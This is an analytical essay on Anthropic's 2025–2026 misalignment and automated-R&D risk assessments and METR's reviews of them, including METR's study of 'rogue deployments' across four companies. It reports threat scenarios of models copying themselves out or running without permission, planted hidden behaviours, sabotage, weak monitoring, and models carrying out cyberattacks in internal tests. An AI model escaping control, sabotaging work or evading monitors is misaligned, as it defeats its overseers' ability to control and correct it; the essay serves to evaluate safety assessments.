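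Irreversible harm needs a different argument, because one attempt may be enough to cause it. Anthropic argues that if a model copied itself outside the company or kept running inside it without permission, staff would probably detect and stop it before it did catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, or that an escape by Model 2 would do little damage. For models used outside Anthropic, the company relies more on lower volume and more cautious use, and calls mitigation only "somewhat likely".

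### The pathways nobody listed

Anthropic's argument for giving the catch-all scenario a small weight is that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Its assessors thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found eight pathways. For each, they argue either that it is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it in time.

But a person who had missed an important pathway would say the same. A careful search is some evidence that little was missed, but it can't show how much remains. Rasmussen's team had a stronger argument for reactors because physics limited where a large release could come from. Anthropic might be able to make a similar argument based on what its models can access. If every route to catastrophe required access to one of a few systems, tight limits on those systems would help even against an unlisted pathway.

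Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designs its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against those eight doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against a ninth. Only pathways the designers hadn't known about could provide that evidence.

Anthropic could directly test how well its safeguards handle surprises. One group would write realistic misaligned actions that follow none of the eight pathways and keep them from the staff who run the monitoring. The fraction that the monitoring caught, such as 16 of 20, would serve as the estimate. The test would measure conditional risk but not the likelihood of an unlisted pathway, and it would still miss anything the group couldn't imagine.

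Anthropic devotes about 12 pages to the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and about two to the sufficiency of its threat modelling. It lists four limitations of the assessment, all concerning the models: stronger covert capabilities, sudden changes with scale, awareness of being tested, and context-dependent misalignment that is worse than expected. It does not include among them that the list of pathways might be incomplete. The experiments with fault trees found that people usually make a catch-all too small, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the named pathways.

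The list of eight is essentially the same as in February, when Anthropic also had a short section on "other pathways". A useful check would be to count the past year's incidents that the February list didn't cover. The check should include the Hugging Face hack and any event that Anthropic excludes because it began with an honest mistake, since readers who care about the harm will want to know where the assessment accounts for such events.

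If the early record of rockets applies here, the unlisted pathways could add almost no risk, or several times as much as the listed ones. Anthropic's argument doesn't show where its models fall in that range.

Existing scenarios can also fail to account for a change in the safeguards. In February, Anthropic named real-time filters among the protections that kept its strongest models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes chats that ran without these filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The assessment listed the threat but also needed a scenario in which part of the system had no filter.

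### Engineered misalignment and the final rating

Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". It argues that it would be hard to plant a capable hidden behaviour that survives training and escapes detection, and that few people would have a reason to try. These two judgements are linked, because a well-funded attacker with a strong motive would also find the task easier.

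Mowshowitz points out that if engineered misalignment is rated a "low" risk, the total risk can't be "very low", since adding the other risks can only increase it.

Anthropic's overall ratings have moved slowly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

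| Assessment | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April the risk rose but its category stayed the same, a common problem with verbal scales. Readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold between October and April, or whether the August step was larger than the one before. Anthropic also wrote in April that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

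Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's own models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that three of the models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

The incidents affected the risk rating mainly by making Anthropic less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the company's claims by themselves would make the risk through the eight pathways "very low", and it raised the rating to "low" because of this uncertainty. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar correction for an argument that may be flawed. But without figures for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, nobody can check whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

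### METR's verdict on misalignment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In October it published its assessment of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

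Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

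Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the product of Anthropic's three factors, but they weren't convinced that dangerous misalignment was very unlikely or that safeguards would stop most of the harm. Their agreement therefore rests mostly on the third factor, the models' limited ability to do harm. That support will weaken for every type of misalignment at once as the models improve. A developer that relied on it would need a new assessment after any large gain in capability, even if nothing else had changed.

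They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would miss it, a "low" rating is as uninformative as a pass on a test that good and bad models pass equally often.

### Automated research and a threshold that may have been crossed

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated research, which is that AI models speed up research so much that people lose control of it or one group gains too much power. In May, METR (2026) examined the February version, in which Anthropic rated the risk "very low". METR agreed with the rating, but found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

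Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. The sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also found that Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research but had overlooked the scenario of a large acceleration before full automation. Assessors who judge "not automated" by imagining ordinary progress leave out the dangerous futures in between, even though "automated" and "not automated" appear to cover every possibility.

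By August, Anthropic was using an updated threshold for automated AI research. SiliconANGLE reports that the threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this threshold but was less confident than before. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

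In November, METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models can cross an early warning threshold without exceeding a risk limit. But by the test Tosoni and colleagues proposed for repositories, the analysis isn't complete enough to settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

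AI developers can also change a threshold more easily than they can reduce a risk. Mowshowitz expects them to change the threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants a much stronger justification for changing a rule when a decision is pending. Changing the threshold at that point has the same effect as adjusting the weights until the total passes.

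METR had much better access for the November review than for the October one, including extensive non-public data, but readers didn't see most of it. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together, so readers who haven't seen it can't repeat the judgement behind METR's conclusion.

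### One scenario at four companies

METR also made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR examined one danger, which it calls a rogue deployment, where a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed against the safeguards). A rogue deployment needs all three, so they work like the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree.

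METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. This conclusion is more informative than a single verdict because it separates a minor event from a severe one. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

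Like any plausibility grade, however, "plausibly" can't serve as a weight, and a company would need a weight to decide how much to spend on prevention. The assessment also left out other ways AI could do harm. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, identifies the indirect undermining of human control as an important exclusion. A company could therefore do well in this assessment and still face a serious risk that METR hadn't set out to measure.

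The participating companies had some influence over what the public learned. Each could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. No company could veto the final report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

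### The procedure's checks applied to all three assessments

The table applies the main checks to Anthropic's misalignment assessments and to METR's study of four companies.

| Check | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, August | METR, four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Eight overlapping pathways and a section on others | A sum of parts that sorts computations rather than futures | A single danger |
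| Explicit weights | Verbal ratings | Verbal ratings | None |
| Catch-all with its own argument | A short section | A claim based mainly on a careful search | None |
| Conditional judgement | Likelihood for different levels of human oversight | Harm and mitigation for each type, with one rating missing | Robustness against different levels of security |
| Way of combining | Overall judgement | A formula, then an increase for uncertainty | Means, motive and opportunity must all be present |

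In the February report, Anthropic considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It considered the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did such tasks with very little oversight. These could be two named scenarios, with a third for the conditions in between. Readers could then ask which scenario describes Anthropic today and which will describe it in six months, but the report gives no weights for these scenarios.

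The August report has the best method of combining judgements, because its formula shows where each one belongs. Nobody can carry out the calculation without numbers, but ranges would be enough to start with. If Anthropic defined a "very low" likelihood as 0.1 to 1 per cent, readers could calculate the result at both ends of the range and see which factor mattered most. They could also work out how large the risk from unlisted pathways would have to be to change the overall rating.

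Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that outsiders can verify such claims yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' statements about the loss of control over AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She adds that no company has published claims that cover all the important questions, so gaps would remain even if every published claim were true.

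Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit the arguments companies have already made. The investigators would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. In a scenario-based assessment, this would help most with the catch-all scenario, because investigators who don't start from a developer's list of pathways are more likely to find pathways missing from it.
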